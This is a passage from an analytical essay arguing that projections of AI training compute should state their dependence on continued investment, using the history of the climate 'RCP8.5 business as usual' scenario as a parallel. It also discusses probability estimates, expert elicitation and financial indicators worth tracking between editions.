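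Many people nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, noted that the phrase makes the scenario sound likely unless society makes a concerted effort to cut emissions. Critics had questioned the scenario's very high emissions and dramatic expansion of coal use. In 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading, according to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021).

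"If current trends continue" can mislead readers about compute in much the same way. It sounds like what will happen if nobody does anything unusual, but fivefold growth until 2030 would need an extraordinary expansion of spending. A name such as "spending grows 1.7-fold a year" makes the condition harder to miss, but readers also need to know what the path requires. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, said he was fine with dropping "business as usual" but found the change "just not very substantive".

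In April 2026, researchers published the scenarios for the next UN climate assessment, leaving out the old highest-emissions scenario. They wrote that its emissions "have become implausible", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. The forum post *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7* notes that the new set has no baseline. Each scenario assumes that governments weaken, keep or strengthen current climate policy, and the current-policy scenario leads to about 2.9°C of warming.

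### Should the condition have a probability?

If an assessment doesn't give a probability, readers will supply their own, as many did with RCP8.5. Sarofim and colleagues later estimated one by combining 10,000 possible emissions paths, based partly on experts' judgements about population, economic growth and emissions, with 1,001 versions of a simple climate model. Heating exceeded 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 in about 0.5% of the combinations, and by 2150 in about 7%.

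Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 exceeded those of the highest standard scenario in only 0.03% of the paths. High heating was about 18 times as likely as high emissions, largely because uncertain carbon and methane feedbacks could add heating even when emissions were lower. Compute likewise depends on more than spending. The largest run could grow 165-fold with slower spending if chips improved faster than expected, or grow less than that despite faster spending if power ran short. An assessment should therefore estimate the probability of the spending path separately from the probability of the compute it might buy.

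The argument against giving any probability is that nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. Researchers have studied future emissions for decades, yet *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* reports no consensus on their probabilities and warns that badly calibrated projections lead to poor decisions. AI investment has a much shorter record, and two earlier infrastructure booms are too few to give a base rate.

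A reasonable compromise is to publish the conditional projection first and then report probabilities from several named groups, without averaging them. Bengio and colleagues already do this for a harder question. They cite a pilot study that asked whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. Readers learn more from seeing both figures than they would from an average of 14%.

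The question about investment should be just as specific. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2028 will exceed $1.1 trillion, $1.6 trillion and $2.3 trillion. The first amount roughly matches the level path in the table, and the other two match the 1.4-fold and 1.7-fold paths, so the answers would show which row each group finds most likely.

### Who can judge it?

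No single profession is well placed to answer, because continued investment depends on several things:

- AI researchers can judge whether more compute will keep producing better models.
- Economists and people who buy software for large companies know more about whether customers will pay for those models.
- Credit analysts and central bank staff are better at judging whether lenders will wait for the revenue.

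Company executives have the best information about their own plans, but they also need to keep investors confident. Investors also have positions to defend. Forecasts from both groups are useful, but an assessment should state these interests alongside the forecasts.

Asking experts for one overall probability can hide disagreement that asking about each step separately would reveal. Suppose one expert sees a 90% chance that AI keeps improving quickly and a 50% chance that investors will fund further growth if it does. Another puts these chances at 50% and 90%. If both assume that growth in spending stops when AI stalls, each gives a 45% chance that spending keeps growing. But a new model that impressed everyone would raise the second expert's estimate much more than the first's, while a successful bond sale would have a much larger effect on the first's.

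It also helps writers describe disagreements correctly. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether exponential growth in inputs will continue, and give the reasons on the sceptical side as limits to current training methods and shortages of data and energy. Some of the strongest doubts in late 2026 are about money. Cahn thinks the technology has never been stronger and still calls the spending unsustainable. If an assessment listed him only as someone who expects slower growth in compute, readers might wrongly take him for a sceptic about AI. A clearer sentence would be:

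Some forecasters expect compute to grow more slowly because they doubt investors will keep paying for it, even though they expect AI to keep improving.

The Report's senior advisers already include an economist, Daron Acemoglu, but one economist can't represent the range of views within economics. A few people who lend to data-centre companies, or who regulate those lenders, would add knowledge that economists and AI researchers don't have.

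### What to watch between editions

An annual assessment can't keep up with a market that falls 10% in a week, but its writers can tell readers which figures would change the projection, and five figures are enough.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending guidance | $720–740 billion for 2026 at the four largest spenders | comes before orders and new capacity | late buildings can lower it |
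| Earned revenue | $27 billion in the third quarter at OpenAI and Anthropic | shows what customers have actually paid | adding cloud revenue counts some sales twice |
| Free cash flow | about −$26 billion in the third quarter at the four largest spenders | shows how much growth needs outside money | one-off costs, such as a fine, can distort it |
| Credit spreads | record price for insurance against a CoreWeave default on November 5 | show each day how risky lenders think the borrowers are | elections and the wider economy move them too |
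| Chip rental prices | high for older chips | show whether computing is scarce | a low price may reflect better new chips |

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a very safe one such as the US government, and the price of default insurance usually moves with it.

Rental prices need a benchmark because the rent for an old chip should fall even in a healthy market. If new chips keep improving at the recent rate, it should fall by about a third a year. A slower fall would suggest that compute is scarce, and a much faster fall would suggest an oversupply.

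The indicators are more useful together. If a company lowers its guidance while rents stay high, it probably can't get buildings or power quickly enough, as happened to Microsoft in October. If guidance and rents fall together, weak demand is the more likely cause, and writers should switch to a lower spending path. Strong revenue with widening credit spreads would suggest financing trouble, which would hurt neoclouds first and might leave the hyperscalers' plans largely intact.

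Credit spreads and rents can change within days, while companies report the other three every quarter. None of the five indicators measures installed compute, which responds only after a delay.

### Objections

A summary can't list every assumption behind a forecast, but writers can choose which to include by asking how much the result would change if each one failed. Whether spending grows or stays level changes the size of the largest training run of 2030 by a factor of about four. Price-performance changes the compute a dollar buys by a factor of about two across Epoch AI's whole uncertainty range, and utilisation matters less. If the summary had to mention any assumption that changes the result by a factor of three or more, it would include investment and omit price-performance and utilisation.

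When Epoch AI projected how many models would cross compute thresholds, it varied only three of its model's six main inputs between scenarios. It chose these three, which included investment, because they were easy to interpret, had data behind them and had a relatively large effect on the results. It treated the other three as ordinary statistical uncertainty.

A second worry is that drawing attention to this assumption will make policymakers complacent, and climate research gives this worry some support. *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (Mann, 2020) pointed out that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) reports that when scientists retired the highest scenario in 2026, President Trump posted that the UN's climate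 committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

That attack was easier to make because so many people had treated a conditional scenario as a forecast. If an assessment presents fivefold growth as the normal course of events and spending then slows, critics can use the error to dismiss its other findings. Stating clearly that the growth depends on continued investment won't stop every misleading attack, but the writers can point to that statement in reply.

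Writers can also reduce complacency by stating what doesn't depend on the assumption. For example, the *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* (2026) from WCRP, the international body that coordinates climate modelling, describes the new, lower top scenario and then warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. An AI assessment could add that the largest runs could still grow about 40-fold if spending stayed level, that existing models would remain in use, and that AI progress sped up in 2026 without faster growth in compute.

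Investment could also rise faster than the trend, as it does in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario. Recent surprises have mostly been upward. The four largest spenders raised their combined plans for 2026 by about 14% between January and October. A projection for the next year or two should therefore include a path above the trend.

There is less room to exceed the trend by 2030, because doubling every year would bring the five companies' spending to $12.7 trillion, more than a third of US GDP. A single developer could still exceed its own trend by taking chips from rivals or using government money, so the largest training run has more room to exceed its trend than the industry total does.

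Finally, a spending figure may be out of date before an assessment appears. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited plans by Meta to spend $65 billion and by OpenAI to spend $500 billion, without giving the period for either. Meta had already spent $72 billion in 2025. CBO (2026) handles the same problem by giving exact cut-off dates. Its February outlook reflects trade policy as of November 20, 2025, and economic developments as of December 3. An AI assessment could date its spending figures in the same way and include a table of several spending paths, so that readers could switch to another row when companies changed their plans.

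CBO also breaks down the changes in its projections between editions. According to Swagel, its projection of the deficit for 2026 to 2035 rose by $1.4 trillion in a year. New laws added $3.4 trillion and changes in the economy added $0.7 trillion, while higher tariffs and technical changes reduced it by $2.7 trillion. If an AI assessment broke down changes in its compute projections this way and its projection for 2030 fell by half, readers could see whether companies had cut their spending or chips had improved more slowly than expected.
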